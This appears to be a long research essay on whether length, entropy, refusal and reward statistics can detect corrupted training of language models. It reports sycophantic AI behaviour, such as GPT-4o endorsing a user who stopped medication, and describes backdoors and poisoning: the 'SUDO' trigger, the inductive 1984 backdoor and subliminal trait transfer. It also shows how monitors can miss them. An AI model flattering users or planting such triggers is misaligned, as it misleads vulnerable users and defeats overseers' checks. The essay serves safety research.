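$$\mathrm{gap}_0 = \ln\frac{p_0(\hat{a})}{p_0(x)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{push} = \mathrm{gap}_0 - \ln\frac{p_s(\hat{a})}{p_s(x)}$$

The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap. Two checkpoints may therefore have identical probabilities, and so identical entropy, on every neutral question, even though one is far easier to push than the other.

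Entropy can still miss sycophancy when the test prompts include user suggestions. Suppose a model gives its own answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.9, which is a logit gap of 2.2. If the suggestion shifts the gap by 2.2 toward the other option, the two options become equally likely and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. A shift of 4.4 swaps the probabilities and returns entropy to 0.33, as in the earlier yes/no example, so a strongly sycophantic checkpoint can have the same entropy as one that ignores the user.

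In the checkpoints that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training made answers firmer but also made the models more likely to give way when a user objected. When the objection offered no reason or alternative, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, at every level of initial certainty. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained checkpoints abandoned firm answers about as often as weak ones.

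A developer who tracked entropy on neutral questions across these stages would probably have seen it fall. Such training is expected to make answers firmer, so the fall would have looked like progress. The developer could not have told from its size how the model responds when a user objects.

### Telling sycophantic text by its wording

The words of a response carry some information that its length and entropy don't capture. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) searched the written reasoning of four models for the sentences that committed them to a user's wrong answer. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami asks a geology question and suggests a wrong answer that mentions tidal waves. The model favours the correct answer until it brings up the tsunami.

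To find sycophantic anchors, Duszenko cut the reasoning off before and after each sentence and had the model complete it 20 times from each point. A sentence counted as an anchor if including it lowered the share of correct completions by at least a chosen amount. He had already checked that the models usually answered the same questions correctly without pressure from a user.

In one model, the word "user" appeared ten times as often in these anchors as in sentences that committed it to the correct answer. Yet a rule based only on that word was 50% to 56% accurate, where chance is 50%. The word may be too rare, since the rule misses every anchor that lacks it. Duszenko takes the result to confirm that vocabulary alone doesn't explain what his detectors find. But a classifier that used the frequency of every word reached 72% to 77%, and in the Falcon model it outperformed a detector with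 access to the model's internal activity.

Word frequencies can therefore reveal a broad change even though they are unreliable for a single sentence. For a classifier with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of $a$, a change of $\Delta$ in the true share of sycophantic text changes the flagged share by

$$(2a-1)\,\Delta$$

At 75% accuracy, a rise from 10% to 20% in sycophantic answers would raise the flagged share by five points. With 10,000 answers per checkpoint, that is at least seven standard errors. At 53% accuracy, roughly that of the single-word rule, the flagged share would rise by only 0.6 points, which sampling noise could easily hide.

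This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the classifier works equally well on whole answers and on both checkpoints. An ordinary update that changes a model's vocabulary could raise the share of flagged answers without any increase in sycophancy. The classifier also needs labelled examples of sycophancy, so a developer has to suspect the failure before building it.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) gives further evidence that wording can differ when length does not. In the test conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back by saying, for example, "No, that's false." The researchers collected the next response from Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B and labelled it as sycophantic or not. Gemma's responses were sycophantic for 74% of the false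 claims and 26% of the opinions, while Llama's were sycophantic for 34% and 44%, respectively.

They then removed the longest and shortest examples from each class until the average conversation length was the same in both, which left 500 examples per class. A word-frequency classifier still rated a random sycophantic response above a random non-sycophantic one 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the type of claim. Stock phrases probably helped the classifier, since some of Gemma's sycophantic responses include "You're right to push back."

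The researchers made the lengths equal themselves, so the match is not evidence that sycophancy leaves length unchanged. They don't report how large the gap was before trimming. Even that figure would have limited value, because they had already cut each response down to the part that showed whether the model had given way. A full answer might have continued with an explanation, an apology or a new argument, the parts most likely to differ in length.

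### Whether approval also rewards length

There is a good argument that sycophancy should be detectable from output length in practice. Developers often train models to earn the approval of users, or of a preference model, which predicts what people would approve of. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models often favour longer answers, even when the extra length adds no substance. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which users rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. If the same reward favours both length and sycophancy, training that optimises it hard should increase both.

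Warmth may strengthen the link between sycophancy and longer answers. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that models trained to be warm and empathic were more sycophantic. Warm answers might also be longer, because sympathy and encouragement add words. So a developer who sees answers grow longer after training on user approval has good reason to test for sycophancy.

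Studies that measured both length and sycophancy disagree about whether sycophantic answers are longer or shorter. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every post, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Telling people they did nothing wrong may take fewer words than explaining what they did wrong.

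*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of Gemini models, found the opposite overall. Across 1,200 responses, longer ones tended to score higher for sycophancy (correlation 0.18). When the user appealed to authority, the correlation was 0.55. The paper acknowledges that the judge models may have scored responses higher just for being longer. But when users wanted praise for themselves, the correlation was −0.16, because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process both images and text, found only a weak correlation between reasoning length and sycophancy, whose sign varied across models and conditions.

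These results are compatible if different kinds of sycophancy affect length differently, with elaborate flattery adding words and the omission of criticism removing them. A monitor that uses length to detect sycophancy would therefore have to flag both increases and decreases, and could still miss an update that increased both kinds, because the mean length might not change.

The effect on mean length may also be small. At about four characters per token, the Reddit difference is about 31 tokens. If an update raised the share of endorsing answers by 20 points, the mean would fall by about six tokens on prompts of this kind. With 10,000 answers per checkpoint and the variation assumed earlier, that is less than two standard errors. This estimate is rough because it treats a difference between answers from existing models as if training had caused it.

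Lamparth and colleagues also tested the link more directly by training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning with a preference model and subtracted a penalty for every token. They trained four models in each of three settings, with no penalty, a weaker penalty and a stronger one. Under the stronger penalty, mean response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the rate at which the models changed their answers to suit the user did not change significantly. Shortening responses therefore doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy, even when the same reward shapes both.

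The penalty did have other effects. The models' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while their accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on MMLU did not change. A developer who had added the penalty to make answers shorter would have expected the drop in length and might have seen it as proof of success. (Stated confidence is the probability a model puts into words, so it need not match token entropy.)

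The experiment also shows why length might stop working as a warning. If a developer penalises long answers but still rewards approval, sycophancy can grow without the extra length that would otherwise accompany it. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out that the pressure had moved to another bias. They recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

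Sycophancy can also increase before any preference training, which further weakens the argument from a shared reward. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how often three families of open models gave up correct answers under pressure at successive stages of training. In SmolLM3, most of the rise came during an intermediate stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and preference training had no further effect. In Tülu 3, most of it came during fine-tuning on supplied answers, and preference training added another 7.2 points. Social forms of sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct criticism, rose sharply in all three families during fine-tuning on supplied answers. Some of the base models' responses were malformed, which makes the starting points less certain.

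Approval could still have played an indirect part, because people or other models may have written the supplied answers in a style that users like. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence about preference training as mostly observational and unable to cleanly separate the causes. Either way, sycophancy may appear even when no approval reward is making answers longer.

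### Traits as directions inside a model

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues described a way to measure how training shifts sycophancy and other traits inside a model. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged a trait and under instructions that discouraged it. They then averaged the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, which they called the persona vector for that trait.

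"Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models" studied three traits, labelled evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were fine-tuned on data that displayed one of these traits or contained mistakes in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Some of the data sets with mistakes also strengthened the three traits. The further a model's activity had moved along a trait's persona vector, the more strongly its answers showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

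Chen and colleagues measured general capability with MMLU. Suppressing a trait in a finished model by pushing its activations away from that trait could lower the MMLU score. Pushing the activations towards the trait during training, so that training changed the weights less in that direction, limited the shift towards the trait and largely preserved the score.

Baez and colleagues used similar vectors to change sycophancy without retraining. Varying the vectors' strength changed how often Gemma gave way by as much as 82 points, and how often Llama did by as much as 59. The researchers kept the strength low enough that no more than 10% of responses were too unclear to classify. This shows that agreement can change greatly without the text becoming incoherent, although the researchers deliberately looked for strengths that would achieve this.

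The experiment also shows that a test for one kind of sycophancy can miss another. In Llama, the vector for agreeing with opinions changed the rate at which the model endorsed an opinion by 59 points, but the vector for accepting false claims changed it by only 19. In Gemma, either vector changed both kinds of sycophancy. A targeted evaluation that used only false claims might therefore work well for Gemma but miss much of a shift in Llama.

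### Style and preference

A change of persona is much easier to detect when the model's writing style also changes. If a model began to answer as a pirate, its vocabulary would change at once, and its output length and token entropy might well change too. A change in the model's preferences that leaves its usual style intact affects those statistics much less.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give bird species outdated names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then often behaved as though it were living in that century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. Some answers used archaic language, which could plausibly affect length or entropy. Others were modern in style but wrong about the date. For example, the model named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, which replaces one short phrase with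 another.

Fine-tuning a model on 90 facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music, produced a more dangerous persona. The model took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned, although each fact was harmless and did not identify him by itself. A monitor that rated training examples one at a time, like the one that caught some of Lamerton and Roger's poisoned transcripts, would have had nothing obvious to flag.

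In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model only on good behaviour, using the benevolent goals of the robot in the second Terminator film. When a prompt said the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the robot's murderous goals from that film. They call this an inductive backdoor, because the model inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already knew. A developer's ordinary test prompts would be unlikely to mention 1984, and searching the training data for the trigger would not help, because no example paired that year with the bad behaviour.

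*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, comes even closer to changing only a preference. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that was not a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A control student trained on lists from a teacher without that instruction did not develop the preference.

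The question asked for one word, so "owl" and "dolphin" are answers of about the same length, and neither is a refusal. Entropy is more informative because the student's choices became more concentrated. Suppose the entropy among the other animals stays at 1.5 nats. As the probability of "owl" rises from 12% to 60%, the entropy of the choice falls from about 1.69 to 1.27 nats. But if only one test prompt in 1,000 asks about favourite animals, the average over all prompts falls by about 0.0004 nats.

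Training on lists of numbers might also shorten the student's other answers. But the control student's answers should shorten by about as much, so comparing their lengths would not help a developer find the preference for owls.

The method can also transmit harmful traits. For a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights, and it generally disappeared when their base models differed. Such matches are common in practice, because developers often train a new checkpoint on text from an earlier version of the same model.

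## Reward errors: inversion everywhere and inversion on rare inputs

A bug in the reward can make reinforcement learning reverse a model's behaviour even when none of the training examples are bad. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a run in which such a bug affected every input.

### The 2019 inversion

The researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy style. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations of each passage, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ the original model and $r$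 the reward model's score, the total reward for a continuation $y$ of a passage $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which on average equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the new model from the old.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. They note that this would usually produce incoherent text. Flipping the whole of $R$, for instance, would reward the model for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The paper does not print the faulty code, but its description fits a run that maximised

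$$-r(x,y) - \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Training now rewarded low scores, while the penalty still worked as intended. The best possible model under this reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the original model's probability. The factor $\rho$ keeps the text fluent, because a continuation that the original model would almost never write stays improbable unless its score is extremely low. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on a similar task with no penalty, it wrote strings such as "instantly easily easily easily".

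Labellers were instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the inverted reward favoured it. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account. Both accounts suggest letting any labeller stop a run, as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers stop a production line, but neither mentions an automatic alarm.

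Neither account reports canary statistics for the faulty run, so we can only infer them. Output length could not have changed, because every continuation in this task had 24 tokens. Refusal rate would have stayed at zero, because GPT-2 had never learned to refuse. Entropy would probably have fallen as the model narrowed to one kind of content, but the model also narrows in a healthy run, towards cheerful content.

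Even KL divergence might have looked normal, because the researchers adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold it near 10 nats per continuation for this task. If the faulty run had the same setting, its divergence would have been about the same as a healthy run's. A divergence of 10 nats is enough to pick the most extreme of about 60,000 continuations, according to Beirami and colleagues' formula, so anyone who read a few of the faulty run's continuations would have seen the problem.

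Refusal rate should be a much better way to detect a full inversion in a modern assistant. If the reward normally favours refusing harmful requests, the inverted reward favours complying with them, so the refusal rate on those requests should fall sharply.

### A sign error on some prompts

Now suppose the bug affects only a fraction $q$ of prompts. If the model cannot tell those prompts from the others, the errors mostly cancel. Let $g$ be the average change that one training step would make with the correct reward. The affected prompts push the model by $-g$ instead, so the average change is

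$$(1-q)\,g + q\,(-g) = (1-2q)\,g$$

With $q$ = 0.1%, training keeps 99.8% of its strength and goes in the same direction. It reverses only if $q$ exceeds one half.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same factor for rewards that mark each answer right or wrong. They define $J$ as 1 minus the share of wrong answers that earn the reward, minus the share of right answers that do not. If both shares equal $q$, then $J = 1-2q$. In their analysis, the sign of $J$ determines whether the model improves or gets worse, and its size mainly affects how fast.

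They tested this with GRPO, a training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 programming problems and corrupted the verdicts on its answers at random, so the errors followed no pattern the model could learn. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems.

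| $J$ | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers not rewarded | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At $J$ = 0.7, the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with a perfect reward. If the gain shrinks in proportion to $J$, a random sign error on 0.1% of prompts would reduce it by about 0.02 points, which is far too little to detect with a test of 594 problems. About three training steps beyond the original 1,410 would make up for the loss.

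The factor also appears in preference training. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a method designed to tolerate random errors in preference labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed, the paper's bound on the model's shortfall grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, an increase of about 0.2% when one label in 1,000 is reversed.

If the model can tell the affected prompts apart, the errors need not cancel. Perhaps the affected prompts all ask for an answer in the same rare format. Let $c$ be the fraction of the push from ordinary prompts that carries over to prompts in that format. If every prompt pushes equally hard, the net push on the affected prompts is

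$$\big[c\,(1-q) - q\big]\,g$$

When $c = 1$, this is the earlier result, $(1-2q)\,g$. When $c = 0$, it is $-q\,g$, so the model learns the opposite behaviour on the affected prompts and the normal behaviour everywhere else. For $q$ = 0.1%, the coefficient of $g$ is negative only if $c$ is below about 0.001. Most formats share more than that with ordinary prompts, so the model would probably improve on the affected prompts too, at least at first.

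A rare sign error may have little effect in a short run but more as training continues. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, so ordinary prompts contribute less to the updates as the model learns to answer them correctly. The inverted reward can then determine what the model learns on the affected prompts, but only if the model still gives some wrong answers there to be rewarded.

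### Logged reward

Developers also watch the average reward during training, but a sign error can corrupt the average they log. Suppose a correct answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and the bug swaps these rewards on 0.1% of prompts. In the worst case, the model learns to answer those prompts incorrectly almost always.

| | Before training | After training with the bug | After training without it |
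|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary prompts | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct on affected prompts | 60% | 5% | 80% |
| Correct overall | 60% | 79.925% | 80% |
| Average logged reward | 0.5998 | 0.80015 | 0.80000 |

The logged reward rises throughout and ends slightly higher than in a healthy run. Slicing doesn't help, because the logged reward on the affected prompts rises from 0.40 to 0.95 and looks like the fastest progress in the whole run. (If the developer logs the score before the faulty line of code changes its sign, the same slice shows a fall from 0.60 to 0.05.)

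The canary statistics would not help much either, because averaging dilutes a change on one prompt in 1,000 just as it dilutes the effect of a rare trigger.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured a related error on a larger scale by training a mathematics model with an answer key in which every answer was wrong. The key rewarded one particular wrong answer to each problem, whereas a sign error would reward all of them. The wrong answers came from the base model, so the model found them easily. Its average logged reward was 149% higher than in a run with correct answers, but its final accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower on the three groups of benchmarks.

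In this experiment, entropy was 9% lower on average than in the run with correct answers, and responses to problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. When a tenth of the answer key was wrong, the AIME responses were 76 tokens shorter than with a correct key. If the effect is proportional to the error rate, errors on 0.1% of problems would shorten them by less than one token, although Zhu and Kang tested no rate between zero and 10%.

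These comparisons also needed a second run with a correct answer key, which a developer unaware of the error would not have. The model trained on wrong answers still did better than the base model when it had one attempt at each problem, and did worse only when it had several. So a developer who tested single attempts would have seen rising reward and higher accuracy, and could have mistaken the fall in entropy for another sign of progress.

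### Flipped preference labels

The closest controlled evidence on rare sign errors comes from studies of poisoned preference data. If an attacker adds a trigger to some prompts and reverses the labellers' choices on them, the reward model is trained on a sign error that affects only those prompts.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, did this with a public set of comparisons in which labellers had chosen the less harmful of two responses. They added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected responses for those prompts. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the altered data preferred the harmless response.

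| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

If the unpoisoned reward model reversed all its verdicts, its accuracy would be 26.9%, so the inversion at 10% was practically complete. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary conversations would have found nothing wrong.

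The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained it with reinforcement learning against the poisoned reward model, using the same prompts. With one pass over the prompts, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. A rate of 3% was enough with two passes, or when all the poisoned prompts concerned murder, although the murder backdoor generalised poorly to other topics. A bug in the reward code would invert the reward directly, without first having to corrupt a reward model, so these thresholds may not apply. They still suggest that a sign error on one prompt in 1,000 could leave the language model's behaviour unchanged.

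On prompts without the trigger, the responses' average score from an unpoisoned reward model stayed about the same as the poisoning rate increased. But the sample responses in the paper did change. Models trained without poison, and most of those trained with up to 5%, gave short replies to harmful prompts, such as "Please don't do this." At 10%, the models of both sizes replied to the same prompts with only three dots.

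That might have shown up in output length, though the replies were already so short that the mean would have dropped by only a few tokens. A refusal counter that matches phrases would also have recorded fewer refusals, because three dots don't match any stock phrase. Rando and Tramèr did not measure either statistic, and they warn that their training process easily produces degenerate text, so the poison may not be the only cause.

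Later work used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a harmful backdoor. It also cites attacks that flipped only 0.3% of labels, but the attackers chose which labels to flip, whereas a bug would not select the most damaging ones.

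*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO with 10% poisoned comparisons. Training raised the share of poisoned pairs in which a Qwen model preferred the attacker's response from 1.3% to 99.6%. A Pythia model changed almost as much. Both models still improved on the benchmark the developer would have checked. However, on new prompts they produced the attacker's kind of response much less reliably. A model can thus learn to rank an answer higher without often writing it, which again limits the damage from a rare labelling error.

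Canary statistics are more likely to detect an attack that aims at longer outputs. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, which flips preference labels so that the model writes unusually long responses when a prompt starts with a trigger word. A developer who measured length on triggered prompts should notice the increase at once. Without knowing the trigger, the developer would face Donoho and Jin's limits and could detect only a very large increase.

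### Accidental errors on some inputs

As *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, training on automatically checked answers uses no preference labels, so it avoids poisoned ones. The checker can still be wrong. When Zhu and Kang re-examined a data set of supposedly incorrect mathematical answers, they found that 16.4% were correct. In some cases, the checker had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format. They also corrected 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries. Training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

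The training software can also introduce such an error. Rad and colleagues note that theirs gave zero reward to any response that hit the length limit, even if it was on track to reach a correct answer. This error penalises long responses, so output length is the statistic most likely to reveal it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to a video by Claudius Papirus, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, training had given the model an incorrect answer to a mathematics problem, and the model repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page summarising Anthropic's findings, gives an estimated frequency of about 0.01% of transcripts. If each episode added 2,000 tokens, the mean length would rise by 0.2 tokens. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that a reward error on a few inputs might be visible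 in the text while leaving the averages almost unchanged.

None of these cases is a true sign error, and the GPT-4o update isn't one either. According to Lambert, a reward based on users' ratings overpowered the primary rewards in that update.

Accidental sign errors are probably easier to find than poisoning experiments make them look. An attacker picks a trigger that ordinary test prompts will not contain, but the prompts affected by a bug may share an easily recognized feature, such as a language or an answer format, that a developer can test directly. With 100 answers per checkpoint in the affected format, the standard error of the difference in mean length is about 35 tokens. A bug that reversed a penalty on long answers would be obvious, because the model would learn to write until it hit the length limit. One that also reversed the KL penalty would probably produce gibberish, as the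 2019 bug would have without its second sign flip.

A bug that reverses only the reward for correctness could still leave all three statistics unchanged on those 100 answers, as the swapped "yes" and "no" did. An accuracy test would catch it, unless the developer grades the test with the same faulty code used in training. That code would count the wrong answers as correct, and the affected format would appear to be the model's best. Grading a few dozen of those answers by hand would expose the error, because the person and the code would disagree about almost all of them.

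## Incident reports: the GPT-4o sycophancy update and later cases

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Its staff monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

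Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the answers users reported. ChatGPT praised an absurd business idea and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. It told another user, who had stopped their medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no experiment measuring how much each change contributed.

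Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of other users. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid it and, as Georgetown Law points out, public data sets for testing it exist. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it.

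OpenAI's A/B test of the update was a poor check on the new reward because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test even if its advice has become worse.

A canary statistic would have helped only if it had changed enough to cross a threshold and OpenAI had then acted on the change.

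### Would the statistics have moved?

OpenAI published no figures for the output length, refusal rate or token entropy of the April version or its predecessor. No outside researcher appears to have published such a comparison either.

It would be hard to compare the sycophantic GPT-4o update with the version it replaced using archived conversations, because the two versions' answers are hard to tell apart. The Decoder (2025) reported an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that free users had the old version back overnight and paying users would get it later on 29 April. An answer from that Monday or Tuesday could therefore come from either version. Token entropy can't be calculated from saved conversations at all, because they contain the words but not the probabilities the model gave them.

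The system prompt complicates the comparison further. According to Georgetown Law, the OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, argued instead that fine-tuning embeds sycophancy in the weights, so a new prompt cannot simply turn it off. OpenAI's actions fit a mixture of the two explanations, since it changed the prompt first and still decided to replace the model. Comparing checkpoints under one fixed prompt shows only the effect of the weights, whereas archived answers reflect both the weights and the prompt.

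The update plausibly made answers longer. Testers worried about its tone and style, which suggests that a reader could notice a difference in the text, and praise and reassurance add words. Users' ratings may also have rewarded length directly, as preference models often do.

But some answers probably became shorter. A careful reply to the user who heard radio signals would have asked about symptoms and urged them to contact a doctor, which takes more than the 12 words of praise quoted above (though the model's full reply may have been longer). The added praise and the missing warnings could cancel out in average length. A small rise seems more likely than a fall, because a model can add praise to almost any answer, and fewer answers need a warning that it could leave out.

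OpenAI's review process gives some indirect evidence about refusal rate. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, and they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, which standard sets of harmful requests also test. The update went ahead, so OpenAI presumably saw no large increase in compliance with such requests. The model may still have refused somewhat less often than its predecessor, since it could pass the evaluations without matching that model's score. Georgetown Law mentions a report alleging that ChatGPT supported plans for terrorism.

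Most of the reported failures, though, came from conversations where neither version had a reason to refuse, such as the one about a business idea.

Entropy could have fallen if the model had learned a few stock compliments, since each would be highly predictable once it began. The drop would have been hard to see in an average. If 20% of answers opened with a 12-token compliment, each of those tokens had 0.5 nats less entropy than the text it replaced, and answers were 400 tokens long, mean token entropy would fall by 0.003 nats. The fresher data and the changes to memory could have raised or lowered entropy by more than that.

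### Would a change have crossed a threshold?

If the April update was the last of the five major updates OpenAI had counted, a developer setting an alarm threshold for it would have had only four earlier updates to base it on. With so few, the threshold would be the largest of those four changes.

That rule gives many false alarms. If all five updates are ordinary, each is equally likely to produce the largest change in a given statistic, so the newest one sets off the alarm with probability 1/5. With three statistics that vary independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

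$$1-\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 \approx 0.49$$

If the statistics tend to move together, the chance is lower, but it cannot fall below 20%.

An alarm that goes off for half of all ordinary updates is weak evidence of corruption. If a developer thinks an update has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and a corrupt update would always set off the alarm, then hearing the alarm should raise that estimate only to about 18%.

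OpenAI could have trained a better reference model by applying the same combined update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward. This was feasible because OpenAI often tests small training changes independently before combining them. Both models would have had the fresher data and the memory changes, so comparing them would have isolated the effect of the new reward. The comparison would have worked less well if sycophancy came mainly from the other changes, or if some of it would have appeared even without the new reward.

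### Would an alarm have stopped the launch?

A small increase in output length probably would not have alerted OpenAI's staff, because the update was supposed to change how the model sounded. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described adjustments meant to make the default personality feel more intuitive and effective. If answers had grown warmer and 15 tokens longer, the staff could have taken this as a sign that the adjustments were working, especially since users in the A/B test liked the result.

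An unexplained change in output length would have given the expert testers some support, but it would not have identified the problem as sycophancy. The best argument that it would have helped is that OpenAI asked whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". But such a change gives a developer a reason to read the answers, and the testers had already read many of them.

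A sycophancy evaluation would have revealed the problem to OpenAI, but it might not have blocked the launch. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination and deception evaluations mostly to track progress and did not usually hold back a release over them. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that OpenAI should certainly have had sycophancy tests, but calls this only part of the story. He also asks what such tests would have shown.

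After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

Anthropic's tests are one example of such an evaluation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an automated audit to score its Claude models for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Over roughly 4,000 investigations per model, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. The comparison has no confidence bounds, but if individual scores have a standard deviation of one point and the investigations are independent, the difference is more than seven standard errors.

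An audit of that size can therefore detect small changes in the average, but only in the behaviour it scores. Anthropic defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. This definition covers the flattery in the GPT-4o update, but it might not fully cover fuelling a user's anger or urging an impulsive decision, which the April version also did.

Users exposed the problem within days of the launch. Their complaints quoted whole answers, whereas the A/B test had added up a small group's reactions. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, so even a rare failure would occur many times a day.

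### The goblins

The 2025 incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok came from changed system prompts, so comparing checkpoints could not have caught them. Several later cases at OpenAI did involve training, including one that was nearly harmless but lasted for months.

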